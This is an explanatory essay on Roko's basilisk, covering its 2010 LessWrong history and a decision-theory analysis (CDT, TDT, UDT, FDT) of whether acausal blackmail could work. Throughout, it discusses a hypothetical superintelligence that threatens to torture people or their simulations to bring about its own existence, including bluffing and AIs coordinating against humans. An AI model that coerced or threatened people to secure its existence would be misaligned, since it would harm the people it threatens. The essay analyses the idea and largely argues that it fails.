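# Roko's basilisk and whether timeless or updateless decision theory makes acausal blackmail work

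## The 2010 post and the decision theories behind it

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a threat from an artificial intelligence that does not exist yet. A user called Roko posted it on 23 July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and AI that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the year before. Roko claimed that a well-meaning superintelligence, once built, might punish people who had known about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) and had not given all their spare income to reducing them. The AI could not reach back in time, so the threat could work only if people living earlier foresaw the punishment and changed what they did. The name "basilisk" alludes to the mythical beast that kills with a glance, by way of David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", about an image that destroys the minds of those who see it. Reading Roko's post was supposedly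 dangerous in a similar way, because the AI would threaten only people who had heard of it.

Roko based his argument on decision theories that Yudkowsky and others were then working out on the site. Many retellings conflate the question of whether the scenario in his post works with the question of whether anyone, in any scenario, can blackmail an agent that follows one of those theories. The scenario in the post could fail even if such an agent is vulnerable to blackmail in other scenarios.

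### Prediction in place of cause

The theories grew out of puzzles in which someone predicts a person's choice in advance. In Newcomb's problem, a near-perfect predictor, usually called Omega, fills two boxes before the player chooses. Omega puts $1,000 in a transparent box. It puts $1 million in an opaque box if it predicts that the player will take only that box, and leaves it empty if it predicts that the player will take both.

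Causal decision theory (CDT), the most popular theory among academic decision theorists, holds that an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. Nothing the player does now can change what is in the opaque box, and taking both boxes always adds $1,000, so the CDT agent takes both. Omega foresaw this and left the opaque box empty, so the agent leaves with $1,000, while players who take only the opaque box leave with $1 million.

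The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Each player cooperates or defects, and the row player's payoffs are these:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Suppose a CDT agent thinks its copy will cooperate with probability p. Cooperating is then worth 2p, and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p), which is 2p + 1. Defecting is worth exactly 1 more whatever p is, so the agent defects. Its copy reasons the same way and defects too, so each gets 1, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. If this is a mistake, it comes from treating p as fixed while deciding, because the agent and its copy cannot choose differently.

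Yudkowsky's answer was timeless decision theory (TDT). A TDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Against a copy of itself, it has only two outcomes to compare, 2 each or 1 each, so it cooperates. In Newcomb's problem, Omega's prediction counts as another place where the procedure's output appears, so the agent takes one box. Yudkowsky set out the theory in a 2010 paper of about 120 pages, but he did not give a formal algorithm. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a hostile outside account that its editors were still revising in 2021, points out this gap. The complaint is fair, because people arguing in 2010 about whether TDT exposed an agent to blackmail had no finished theory to check their arguments against.

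By then Wei Dai, a cryptographer and LessWrong user, had published a rival theory. In August 2009 he wrote that there seemed little hope of Yudkowsky publishing TDT soon, and that he would try to assemble an alternative from the forum's ideas and some of his own. The result was updateless decision theory (UDT). According to LessWrong's reference page, *Updateless Decision Theory*, a UDT agent looks for the best policy, a rule that assigns an action to each observation it might make. It judges policies by its prior beliefs, those it held before observing anything, and then does whatever the best policy prescribes.

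The standard example of what UDT adds to TDT is counterfactual mugging. In the version in Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), God tosses a coin. On tails He would have paid you $1 million, but only if He predicted that you would give Him $5 on heads. The coin lands heads, and He asks for the $5. A TDT agent first takes the result of the toss into account, so it sees only a loss of $5 and refuses. A UDT agent chooses the policy that looked best before the toss. With a fair coin, paying is worth half of $1 million less half of $5, or $499,997.50, and refusing is worth nothing. The UDT agent therefore pays, even though it knows it can no longer get the million.

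Dai's first version picked each action separately by its prior expected value, so an agent using it could fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent sees how a coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets the money only if it would have made the same choice after seeing the other face. Depending on its prior beliefs, it may choose $10. An agent that chooses a whole policy at once takes the $20.

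Updateless reasoning can also justify threats that standard game theory dismisses because carrying them out would harm the threatener. If a thief has already stolen something small, for example, hunting the thief down only adds to the victim's losses, but a person known to hunt thieves down has fewer thieves to deal with. *Updateless Decision Theory* concludes that a UDT agent can rationally carry out such a threat, provided the policy deters well enough that the agent seldom has to do so. A CDT agent would need precommitment, a way to bind itself in advance to an act it may later prefer not to do, whereas a UDT agent behaves as if it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make.

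Yudkowsky and Nate Soares introduced functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017, so it played no part in the original dispute. It succeeds TDT and adopts ideas from UDT, including the focus on policies. Proponents of these theories still disagree about how to work out what would follow if a procedure gave a different output. TDT and FDT use something like a causal diagram, while Dai prefers to treat the output as evidence and ask what else is likely given that output. This disagreement matters less for blackmail than the theories' shared view that a prediction of an agent's choice can count for as much as a physical effect of that choice.

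### From trade to threat

LessWrong users call an exchange between agents who cannot affect each other causally "acausal trade". Each agent acts on a prediction of the other, and the simplest case is cooperation between distant copies. Acausal blackmail is a threat that works only because the target predicts it, with no message or other causal contact from the threatener. Stuart Armstrong had introduced that phrase on LessWrong in March 2010, before Roko's post. He presented acausal blackmail as an implication of TDT, drawing on a decision theory workshop at which Yudkowsky had spoken.

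The LessWrong wiki article on the basilisk simplifies the threat to two agents, Alice, who lives now, and Bob, who will live later. Bob's program does things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. If Alice knows the program exactly and is certain that Bob will exist, she can work out now how he will respond to her choice, so she seems to have a reason to leave him the money.

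Whether the threat works depends largely on how Bob makes decisions. If he is a CDT agent, it fails. By the time he runs, Alice has already either paid or not, so hurting her gains him nothing, and she can see this in his code. If he is a TDT or UDT agent, he may reason differently. Alice's model of him is in effect running his own program, so it made the same choice he will make, and she based her decision on it. To Bob, this looks like the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, except that he can now use the correlation to extract money.

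### What Roko argued

Roko's post was called "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", and the threat was only one part of it. The day before, he had written that dedicated donors find it hard to give everything to a cause without neglecting the people they love. He had in mind the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), the organisation behind LessWrong. Roko was an intern at SIAI, which is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

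The AI in his scenario was the one SIAI hoped for. Yudkowsky had proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as the goal for a safe superintelligence: it should do what humanity would want if it knew more and reasoned better. Roko imagined a "singleton", a single superintelligence in charge of the world, that had this goal and also made decisions acausally. His argument then runs:

1. A good AI wants to exist sooner, because people suffer and die every day that it might have helped.
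2. It can precommit to punishing people who knew about existential risk and did not give all their disposable income to reducing it.
3. Those people can predict that it will do so.
4. So they are under pressure now, before the AI exists, to give more.

Roko's AI would punish only people who knew of the risk, because punishing those who could never have foreseen it would influence nobody. He concluded that the future might be pleasant for everyone who had ignored the problem and hellish for many of those who had worked on it, "say, the least generous half". A donor who reasoned this through and gave more out of fear would show that the threat could influence them, and so become a more attractive target. If the donor had died in the meantime, the AI might punish a simulation of them instead, which adds the assumption that people now would, or should, care what happens to a copy of themselves.

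Step 1 is mostly a claim about ethics. Roko conceded that the punishment would be unjust but insisted that a utilitarian would commit just that sort of injustice. Steps 2 and 3 depend on decision theory. Yudkowsky has denied that the AI would have any reason to carry out the punishment. He has also argued that rational agents ignore blackmail, in which case step 4 would not follow. Either objection alone would be enough to defeat the scenario.

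Roko argued that building this AI would lead to torture, so nobody should build it. People often misread him as urging them to serve it. Rob Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, quotes an exchange from the original comments in which another user objected that threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob with pitchforks to SIAI's gates than more donations. Roko agreed and said he was on the side of the mob. He wanted SIAI to replace CEV with a goal that "can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers", meaning people who work or donate to reduce existential risk.

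The post offered frightened donors a private way out, which may have added to the confusion. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, someone who buys a lottery ticket wins in some branch of the universe. On Roko's account, a donor who bought a ticket and firmly resolved to give any winnings to AI research would have kept their side of the bargain for the price of the ticket. When asked in the comments whether he was doing this himself, Roko answered "sure". So he took the threat seriously enough to hedge against it, which is still far from recommending the AI.

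### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky replied with a furious comment, partly in capitals, that called Roko an idiot, and within about four hours he had deleted the post and its discussion. Roko had mentioned that someone at SIAI was having nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky said he wanted to prevent more. He also said he did not want people to think about distant superintelligences in enough detail to give the superintelligences a motive for blackmail. He then banned the topic, and moderators removed later comments without notice. In *Best career models for doing research?*, a LessWrong thread from December 2010, one user describes wondering why nobody had answered a remark about the Roko post, then discovering that the remark was gone. The ban lasted until October 2015.

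Yudkowsky later wrote on Reddit that he had thought it obvious that no AI built on CEV would torture people for having heard of Roko's idea. He worried about the whole class of similar scenarios, because some unknown variant might survive the obvious objections. He thought reading about any of them did nobody any good, so he saw no reason to leave the post up. He also said he had been indignant that Roko had published the idea despite believing it was dangerous. This recollection is much calmer than his 2010 comment, in which he wrote of "a genuinely dangerous thought", but the 2010 texts partly support it. In the comment he doubted that anyone, himself included, knew enough detail to be at risk, and in his deletion notice he hoped that all the issues in the post were false. He seems to have considered the danger unlikely but still enough reason to suppress the post.

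Roko left the site and deleted everything he had written there. He returned briefly a few months later to say that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas. He put the probability of harm at about 1 in 500, which he did not consider very small. By 2020, according to RationalWiki, he was comparing the basilisk to Pascal's wager and thought it open to the same reply: for every imagined AI that punishes one kind of conduct, one can imagine another that punishes the opposite.

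### How the ban came to look like belief

Readers outside LessWrong saw a founder shouting about superintelligences and a topic nobody was allowed to discuss. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the affair to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong and claimed that the site's users really believed the idea. The editor had inferred this from Yudkowsky's comments. The claim was hard to correct because the ban stopped LessWrong users from explaining what they thought, and the deleted threads had consisted largely of arguments against the basilisk. For several years RationalWiki was the main source on the subject. In 2014 David Auerbach wrote in *Slate* that LessWrong's users were freaked out by the basilisk, and other outlets recast Roko's warning as an appeal to help the machines or suffer. Bensinger observes that none of these accounts cites anyone who used the argument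 to raise money or recruit people. Even so, the view that LessWrong's users believed the idea has persisted. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a blog post from July 2026, still presents the basilisk as a "belief" that came from Yudkowsky's website.

The basilisk frightened some people. Beth Singler (2018), in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, an anthropologist's study of the episode as a form of implicit religion, describes "uproar and anxiety" on the forum, and distressed readers emailed RationalWiki's editors. The closest thing to a count of how many people took it seriously is a 2016 survey that asked current and former LessWrong users whether they had ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk. Of the 1,606 who answered, 1,275 (79.4%) said no, 142 (8.8%) said yes, and 189 (11.8%) said yes, but only because they worried about everything. The respondents were self-selected,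 so the percentages are rough, and some may have felt anxious about the argument without thinking it sound.

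## Whether a future AI would have reason to carry out the threat

The simplest objection to the basilisk is that once the AI exists, punishing people for what they did earlier uses resources and gains it nothing. The same objection defeats a CDT Bob. LessWrong commenters raised it when Roko posted, and Yudkowsky later called it the most blatant obstacle to the idea.

If the AI uses CDT, the objection is decisive. A CDT agent that can rewrite its own code would sometimes have a good causal reason to turn itself into an agent that carries out threats, for instance if it expected people to read its code tomorrow and then decide whether to obey it. But the rewrite can affect only predictions that people make afterwards. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) includes a case called retro-blackmail, in which a blackmailer predicts an agent's behaviour from its original source code and the agent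 has a chance to rewrite itself to refuse all such demands. CDT does not recommend the rewrite, because it cannot change a prediction based on the old code. The CDT agent in this case is the target, but a CDT threatener would reason the same way about people who lived before it. It might make itself frightening to its contemporaries, but it would have no reason to punish donors from 2010.

### What Bob gains by punishing

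In LessWrong's model, Alice reads Bob's code and acts first. If Bob uses TDT or UDT, he considers what she would have done if code like his hurt people who did not pay. If she would have paid, punishing her unless she pays is a good policy, and when it works he never has to hurt her. Telling him that punishment is useless after the fact will not change his mind. Yudkowsky granted this in a 2014 Reddit reply, writing that most challenges to the view that rational agents defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma also challenge the obvious reason why the basilisk would fail.

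Bob still has to check that the policy is worth its cost. Suppose Alice's help is worth B to him and punishing her costs him c. She helps with probability p₀ if he makes no threat, and with probability p₁ if he does. Without the threat he can expect p₀B. With it he can expect p₁B, less the cost of punishing her whenever she refuses, which comes to (1 − p₁)c. The threat therefore pays only if

(p₁ − p₀)B > (1 − p₁)c

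Nobody knows the real values, but it helps to try some. Let B be 1,000, c be 10 and p₀ be 0.1.

| Bob's policy | Chance that Alice helps | Bob's expected payoff | Compared with no threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0.1 | 100 | 0 |
| Real threat that sways her | 0.2 | 192 | +92 |
| Real threat that leaves her unmoved | 0.1 | 91 | −9 |
| Bluff that sways her | 0.2 | 200 | +100 |

When punishment takes so few resources, the threat does not have to work very well. Bob breaks even once p₁ reaches about 0.109, so raising the chance of help by less than one percentage point is enough. A reader raised roughly this worry in a comment on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), a post by the LessWrong moderator Raemon, asking why an AI could not simply reason that torture makes cooperation slightly more likely and is therefore worth the resources.

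The disutility c of carrying out the threat may not be small, though, because it includes whatever the AI dislikes about torturing people as well as the computing power used. With p₁ at 0.2, the threat is no longer worthwhile once c exceeds 125, an eighth of the value of the help. Yudkowsky thought that torture and blackmail go against the human values an AI built on CEV would act on, which would make c large. Roko expected the AI to go ahead. Their disagreement is about ethics, and no decision theory can settle which value of c is right.

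Yudkowsky also suggested in 2010 that a friendly AI could cancel out whatever blackmailers gained. In the example, a threat that sways Alice gains Bob an extra 100 in expected help. If a friendly AI cancelled that gain, he would be 8 worse off than if he had never made the threat. This would work only if the friendly AI were strong enough to do it and Bob foresaw that it would.

### Why bluffing pays better

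The last row of the table is a bigger problem for the basilisk. Bob would always rather bluff, because Alice responds to what she believes he will do, and actually punishing her reduces his payoff. If he can get her to believe in the punishment without carrying it out, he gains 100 instead of 92.

The Alice of the model cannot fall for a bluff, because she has read his code. Suppose instead that she has only a vague idea of him, and let q be the chance that she helps a Bob who is bluffing. Punishing now beats bluffing only if

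(p₁ − q)B > (1 − p₁)c

With the same numbers, the right-hand side is 8, so Alice must be at least 0.8 percentage points less likely to help a bluffer than a real punisher before Bob has a reason to be a real punisher. If she cannot tell them apart, q equals p₁ and the left-hand side is zero. Punishing her is then a waste, however few resources it takes. Fear of torture may well make people more likely to help, but unless they can tell which AIs would carry out the threat, they will be just as afraid of an AI that never tortures anyone.

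In a 2014 reply, Yudkowsky compared the basilisk to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which a player does best if the other side cooperates because it expects the player to do the same, and the player then defects. The AI would defect by letting people believe in the threat and never using resources to carry it out. To rule that out, people would need to know the AI very well. Even two agents who both wanted to cooperate had to know certain things about each other under timeless decision theory (TDT) as Yudkowsky had proposed it. He thought that "literally nobody on Earth", himself included, knew enough to become a target for this blackmail, even if they were trying to.

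He added that nobody has a reason to study a blackmailer that closely, because doing so would only give it a reason to carry out its threat. Two AIs, by contrast, might go to great lengths to understand each other if that let them cooperate with confidence.

This also makes sense of his 2010 warning against thinking about blackmailers "in sufficient detail". Detailed knowledge opens a gap between p₁ and q, and without that gap Bob should bluff. The victim is therefore safer being unable to find out whether the threat is real, whereas an ordinary blackmail victim would want to know.

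Yudkowsky wrote that there were other obstacles, which he would not discuss in case his published argument had a flaw that someone could repair. That was consistent with his views on dangerous information, but it did little to reassure frightened readers, who could not check the unpublished reasons and could suspect that he was only trying to calm them. The argument from bluffing therefore has to be judged without them.

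### Whether a rough model is enough

Raemon reports that LessWrong's moderators hear about once a month from a new user worried about the basilisk or something like it. Raemon answers, following Yudkowsky, that making a specific, conditional deal with an AI requires simulating it in high resolution, which a human vaguely imagining a future AI does not do. Raemon would want at least a planet-sized brain before attempting such a simulation.

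Some LessWrong users think this sets the bar too high. One of them argued in April 2026 that the only relevant part of a superintelligence's mind is the part that decides whether to punish, and that if this part relies on an argument a human can follow, the human already has a good enough model of it. The point has some merit, since even a weak chess player who cannot predict a top program's moves can safely predict that it will value its queen above a pawn.

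Raemon's own post lends the point some support by quoting the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who expects that agents dealing with each other acausally would mostly not use simulations. If A simulates B while B simulates A, the simulations nest without end. Short arguments or formal proofs about each other would take less computation and avoid the regress. Raemon meant this to be comforting, but an anxious reader replied that it made things a bit scarier, since people can make arguments about what a superintelligence might do even though they can't simulate one.

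A human with only a rough model of an AI still can't tell whether it would punish people or is bluffing. Both kinds of AI understand the case for punishment and know that humans may find it convincing. They differ only in whether they act on it, and a human who assumes that last step will get the same answer for both. The user who posted in April 2026 recognized that an AI might work through the human's reasoning in a sealed-off part of its mind and then discard the conclusion. The user replied that, in a theory like TDT, the same logic governs what the AI does and what the human should expect, so if the AI can rationally discard the conclusion, the human was wrong to reach it. But here the user concedes Yudkowsky's point, because the human can't check whether the conclusion was wrong.

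Proofs have the same problem. A person may be able to prove what an AI with a certain decision rule would do, but no proof about the rule helps predict more reliably whether the AI that people eventually build will have it.

A stronger version of the worry is that perhaps a human needs to be only very slightly better than chance at telling punishers from bluffers. In the example, Alice needs to treat them only 0.8 percentage points differently, and with a larger B or a smaller c the gap could be far smaller. One LessWrong user recalls someone asking Nate Soares whether a superintelligence could push the relevant probability below something like 1 in 10²⁴, and Soares answering, "Flatly: yes." That answer is very confident, given that nobody has formalised the argument behind it.

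Predicting an AI's decision slightly better than chance may not be enough to give the AI a reason to punish. Suppose people guess that an AI will punish them because they know something about the company building it. Their guess might be right more often than not, but they would have made the same guess if the AI had decided the other way. On the causal-diagram approach of timeless decision theory, a guess like that gives the AI no reason to punish. Such a reason is harder to rule out on Wei Dai's approach, where an agent treats its own output as evidence, since deciding to punish might be evidence that people had expected it. How much people would need to know about the AI therefore depends partly on a question that the designers of these theories have not settled.

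### Many AIs with conflicting demands

The example so far has had only one AI, Bob. People in Alice's position do not know which AI will exist, and different AIs could want opposite things from them. Suppose AI A will punish anyone who did not help create it, and AI B hates A and will punish anyone who did. If Alice thinks the two are equally likely and equally harsh, the threats cancel, and she helps A no more often than she would have without them. A's threat then belongs in the third row of the table, where A loses 9. Roko later accepted a reply of this kind when he compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager.

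Defenders of the threat answer that the possibilities are not symmetrical. Many people expect someone to build a superintelligence but would not expect an arbitrary god to exist, and nearly any AI with goals would prefer to exist. "Help me exist" is also the best-known demand, so threateners and targets would naturally converge on it.

It is much less clear that the threat amounts to a single demand. Helping one possible AI into existence generally makes its rivals less likely, so two AIs that both want to exist want different things from Alice. Roko's version is famous among humans, but that has little effect on which AI they end up building. Defenders suggest that all the AIs humanity might build could act as a bloc and agree to punish anyone who did not help bring about some AI. But these AIs might have directly opposed values. Those that care about humans might be the largest single group,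 because failed attempts at alignment would produce widely different values, while partial successes would resemble one another. If possible AIs can coordinate at all, they could as easily coordinate against extortion. Critch expects something closer to this, a large society of agents with shared norms in which no single blackmailer matters much. One worried user replied that such norms might not protect humans, just as people's rules about violence mostly leave out farm animals.

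The threats are unlikely to cancel exactly, but the argument doesn't require that. If Alice has no good way to tell which threats outweigh the others, Bob can expect little extra help from threatening her. The argument has less force against Roko's original scenario, in which one particular AI made the fairly clear demand that you give all your spare money to reducing existential risk. It is very strong against the looser versions that people worry about now, in which some unspecified AI wants some unspecified help.

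One worried user asked LessWrong for a single clear reason to dismiss acausal extortion, received a long list of different ones, and concluded that the site agreed that the basilisk does not work but not on why. That is a fair description, though the reasons are mostly compatible. The threat needs an AI that makes decisions in the right way, a target who can tell that the AI is not bluffing, and a demand that the target can identify. People who reject the basilisk tend to pick whichever of these seems least likely to them. The worried user thought that responding to the basilisk changed the chance of something significant happening by more than 1 in 1,000, while another user put the chance of punishment nearer 1 in 10 billion, but neither had much evidence. Another user proposed a more useful test, which is to write out a program that reasons its way into giving in to acausal blackmail and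 then look for the mistake in its reasoning.

The knowledge condition protects people only because they cannot currently tell whether a future AI would carry out its threat. A commenter on Raemon's post agreed that acausal extortion between AIs and humans probably does not work, but was "pretty worried" about what happens once AI exists. Two AIs that could read each other's code would be in a position much closer to Alice and Bob's. The earlier one could tell whether the later one was bluffing, so the later one could no longer benefit from an empty threat. Whether the later AI should make the threat at all would then depend on whether the earlier one, having read the code, would give in.

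## Whether a timeless or updateless agent would give in

Whether Bob gains from a threat depends on what Alice does once she understands it. David Auerbach and Yudkowsky reached opposite conclusions about what an Alice who accepts TDT would do. In a 2014 *Slate* article, which the LessWrong wiki quotes at length, Auerbach wrote that if you are committed to TDT, thinking about this sort of trade makes it more likely to happen. He argued that an AI that saw the blackmail working would go ahead with it, and concluded, "The problem isn't with the Basilisk itself, but with you." In his view, people who rejected TDT had nothing to fear.

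Yudkowsky had claimed the reverse in his angry comment of 2010, writing that there was an "obvious equilibrium" in which you accept every mutually beneficial acausal trade and ignore all acausal blackmail. He had no proof, and said that a proof would have to wait for a better-developed version of TDT. The post *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes his later argument that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, because it can easily behave like one, and nobody gains by demanding money from a rock. So an agent benefits from being able to respond to offers of trade, but not from being able to respond to threats. He made an exception for opponents who will accept a loss just to punish a particular way of reasoning.

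Part of Auerbach's claim is wrong whatever TDT recommends, because rejecting TDT does not protect Alice if she is certain that Bob will exist and will hurt her unless she pays. Paying now would cause him not to hurt her later, so even a CDT agent would pay. Auerbach was right that a threatener has most to gain from people who would give in. The remaining question is whether TDT and its successors make people easy targets.

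### A blackmailer who predicts before she acts

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target, and its publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She has written a program that will publish it unless the target pays her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once she starts the program, it sends the target a letter, and she cannot stop it. She wants the money but does not want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the target will pay, and her predictions are always correct.

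A CDT agent that receives the letter reasons that the program is already running, so paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000. It therefore pays. The blackmailer sent the letter because she predicted this. Before she made her prediction, the agent would have paid to bind itself to refuse.

An FDT agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure responded to a blackmail letter by giving in or by refusing. The blackmailer's prediction depends on that procedure, so it changes with the response.

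| Output on receiving a letter | Does she start the program? | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Yes | $1,000 |
| Refuse | No | $0 |

The FDT agent would refuse, so the blackmailer sends no letter. The agent would refuse even after receiving one, because when it decides what to do given a letter, it still considers worlds in which the letter never arrived. A UDT agent reaches the same result by choosing the policy that looked best before any letter arrived.

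An FDT agent can use the same calculation to tell threats from trades. Suppose a merchant will deliver goods worth $2,000 to anyone she predicts will pay her $1,000 afterwards. An agent that pays gains $1,000 and one that refuses gains nothing, so the FDT agent pays. It needs no special rule against blackmail, because being a payer attracts good offers in the merchant's case and threats in the blackmailer's. In these two examples, at least, Yudkowsky's equilibrium follows from the theory.

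TDT, the theory Auerbach named, may not do as well. If a TDT agent takes the blackmail letter as given, as it does the coin toss in counterfactual mugging, it compares $1,000 with $1,000,000 and pays. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) distinguishes two ways FDT departs from CDT. An FDT agent chooses a rule for deciding without first updating on what it has seen, and it treats other instances of its procedure as depending on its own choice. The paper shows that the first difference alone explains why FDT agents take one box in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent refuses mechanical blackmail for the same reason.

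So Auerbach may have had a point about TDT and ordinary blackmail letters. This does not apply directly to the basilisk, because acausal blackmail involves no letter. Alice has only her own reasoning about Bob, and a TDT agent can ask what Bob would do if that reasoning came out differently. Without a finished version of TDT, nobody can prove whether a TDT agent would give in. According to the LessWrong article, nobody has formally shown that agents using any theory of this family give in to blackmail, or when they would. Nor has anybody formally defined a blackmail-free equilibrium.

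### A blackmailer who makes mistakes

Refusing costs nothing only if the blackmailer never misjudges anyone. Let D be the demand, H the harm, and e the chance that she wrongly threatens someone who would refuse. Someone who would pay always gets a letter and loses D. Someone who would refuse loses H with probability e, which costs eH on average. Refusing is better when eH < D, or

e < D/H

In mechanical blackmail, D/H is $1,000 divided by $1,000,000, or 0.1%.

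| Chance that she threatens a refuser | Average cost of refusing | Cost of paying | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | $110 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 | Pay |

Yudkowsky and Soares show that an FDT agent still refuses to pay when the predictor is imperfect, with a 0.09% chance of error. They then write that the agent pays if the chance of error is 0.011%. This is a slip by their own numbers, since 0.011% is lower than 0.09%, and they presumably meant 0.11%.

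The blackmailer might also overlook some of the people who would pay. If she threatens payers with probability r, they lose only rD on average, and the condition for refusing becomes e/r < D/H. The agent's choice therefore depends on how often she threatens refusers relative to payers. If she sends letters to everyone without predicting anything, e equals r, and an FDT agent pays whenever the demand is smaller than the harm.

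In this model, whether an FDT agent refuses always depends on how accurate the threatener is, so FDT does not simply recommend ignoring the basilisk. If the threatened harm were worth $1 trillion and the demand were still $1,000, the threshold would be one in a billion. An agent who thought that an AI would punish two in a billion refusers would expect to lose $2,000 by refusing, and would pay. Roko's AI asked for much more than $1,000, which raises the threshold, but torture could also be worse than a loss of $1 trillion.

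The blackmailer in the example has a strong reason to be accurate, because every mistake costs her $1,000,000 too. An AI that lost little by punishing people would have less reason to be careful. If it had no reason to punish anyone, e might be zero, but the target would then be safe mainly because of the AI's incentives rather than her own decision theory.

### A blackmailer who reads old code

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* contains two further cases about a wealthy AI that trades on the stock market. A researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million. The researcher is honest and risk-averse, and releases the virus only if sure the AI will pay.

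In the first case, counterfactual blackmail, the researcher has the AI's source code and predicts its response perfectly. An ordinary CDT agent pays, as in mechanical blackmail. A modified CDT agent that chooses whole policies refuses, because it evaluates them as if the threat had not yet been made, when a policy of never paying would still keep the researcher from releasing the virus.

The second case is retro blackmail, where the researcher predicts what the AI will do from a copy of its original code. Choosing whole policies is no longer enough. A CDT agent considers only causal effects, so it sees no point in rewriting itself to refuse payment. If the copy would rewrite itself this way, the researcher will leave the agent alone anyway. If the copy would not, the virus is coming, and paying $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The rewrite therefore cannot help the agent and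 might cost it $50 million. If the agent is certain that the copy would not rewrite itself, it will even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

As in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the agent wrongly treats the copy's decision as independent of its own. Once it takes the logical link between the two decisions into account, only two outcomes are possible. Either both bind themselves and no virus comes, or neither does and the agent loses $100 million, so it binds itself. Resisting retro blackmail therefore requires both departures from CDT that MacDermott and colleagues distinguish.

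| Agent | Counterfactual blackmail | Retro blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Pays | Pays |
| CDT, choosing whole policies | Refuses | Pays |
| UDT or FDT | Refuses | Refuses |

Retro blackmail is the closer analogy to the basilisk, since a distant threatener may also work from a model of the target that the target cannot alter. But it relies on the less developed part of the theory. In 2015 nobody had a satisfactory formal account of these logical links, and in 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares still listed how to discover them as the chief open question. The last row of the table therefore shows the result that the designers of UDT and FDT intend, which nobody has yet derived from a complete theory.

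In XOR blackmail, an honest predictor writes to a homeowner only if exactly one of two things is true: her house has termites, or she will pay $1,000 on reading the letter. Despite the name, this is not a threat. Paying does nothing about the termites, so CDT and FDT agents both refuse. Only followers of evidential decision theory pay, because they choose whichever act would be the best news.

### Someone who already holds the letter

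Wolfgang Schwarz, a decision theorist, refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. After the editors rejected it, he published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He imagines that a blackmailer knows a secret that would ruin you and will keep it for a single payment of $1. "Of course you should pay!" he writes. The blackmailer is extremely reliable, but not infallible, at predicting who will pay, so an FDT agent could still be blackmailed. You are also certain that you will never face a similar situation again, so refusing won't deter future blackmailers. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane because you already have a blackmailer and cannot now choose not to.

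One reply is that FDT does not always recommend refusing. If the blackmailer demands $1 and ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses only if the blackmailer threatens fewer than one in a million refusers. A commenter on Schwarz's post made a similar point in 2022, and Schwarz answered that his objection needs only some blackmailer reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusal. He is right about that, and some defenders of FDT accept the consequence. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn considers a blackmailer who errs once in 10¹⁰⁰ cases and says that the agent should refuse, because paying costs almost exactly $1 on average, while refusing costs far less than a cent. Heighn adds that the decision is first made in the blackmailer's brain, when she predicts it.

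In the 0.09% case, 10,000 people who would pay lose $10 million between them. Among 10,000 who would refuse, about nine get letters, and those nine lose $9 million between them. The refusers do better as a group, but each of the nine could have saved $999,000 by paying. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a decision theory by how the whole group does. Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average, but he thinks a better test is to compare theories problem by problem, however the agent came to face each one, and by that test the nine made a terrible choice.

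Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on what it does in the problem, not on which theory it follows. Schwarz replies that a causal decision theorist could call Newcomb's problem unfair, since the payoff also depends on what is already in the box. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no formal definition of fairness. More examples seem unlikely to settle the argument, and Schwarz says that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

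Another defence is that you may not know whether you are the person holding the letter or the blackmailer's model of that person. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a policy-choosing agent as acting as if it could not tell which it was. In 2020 a reader put a stronger version to Schwarz, quoting a LessWrong user who argued that your decision determines whether you are real or hypothetical. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him merely hypothetical. His answer is convincing if the blackmailer has only made a good guess about his character, but less so if she has run a simulation of him detailed enough to have the same thoughts.

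### Supposing that FDT had a different output

Schwarz also doubts that FDT's central calculation makes sense. What a function outputs for a given input is a mathematical fact. If FDT outputs "refuse" on receiving a letter, the claim that it outputs "pay" is false in the same way as the claim that 7 is even. Yet an FDT agent has to work out what would happen if that claim were true.

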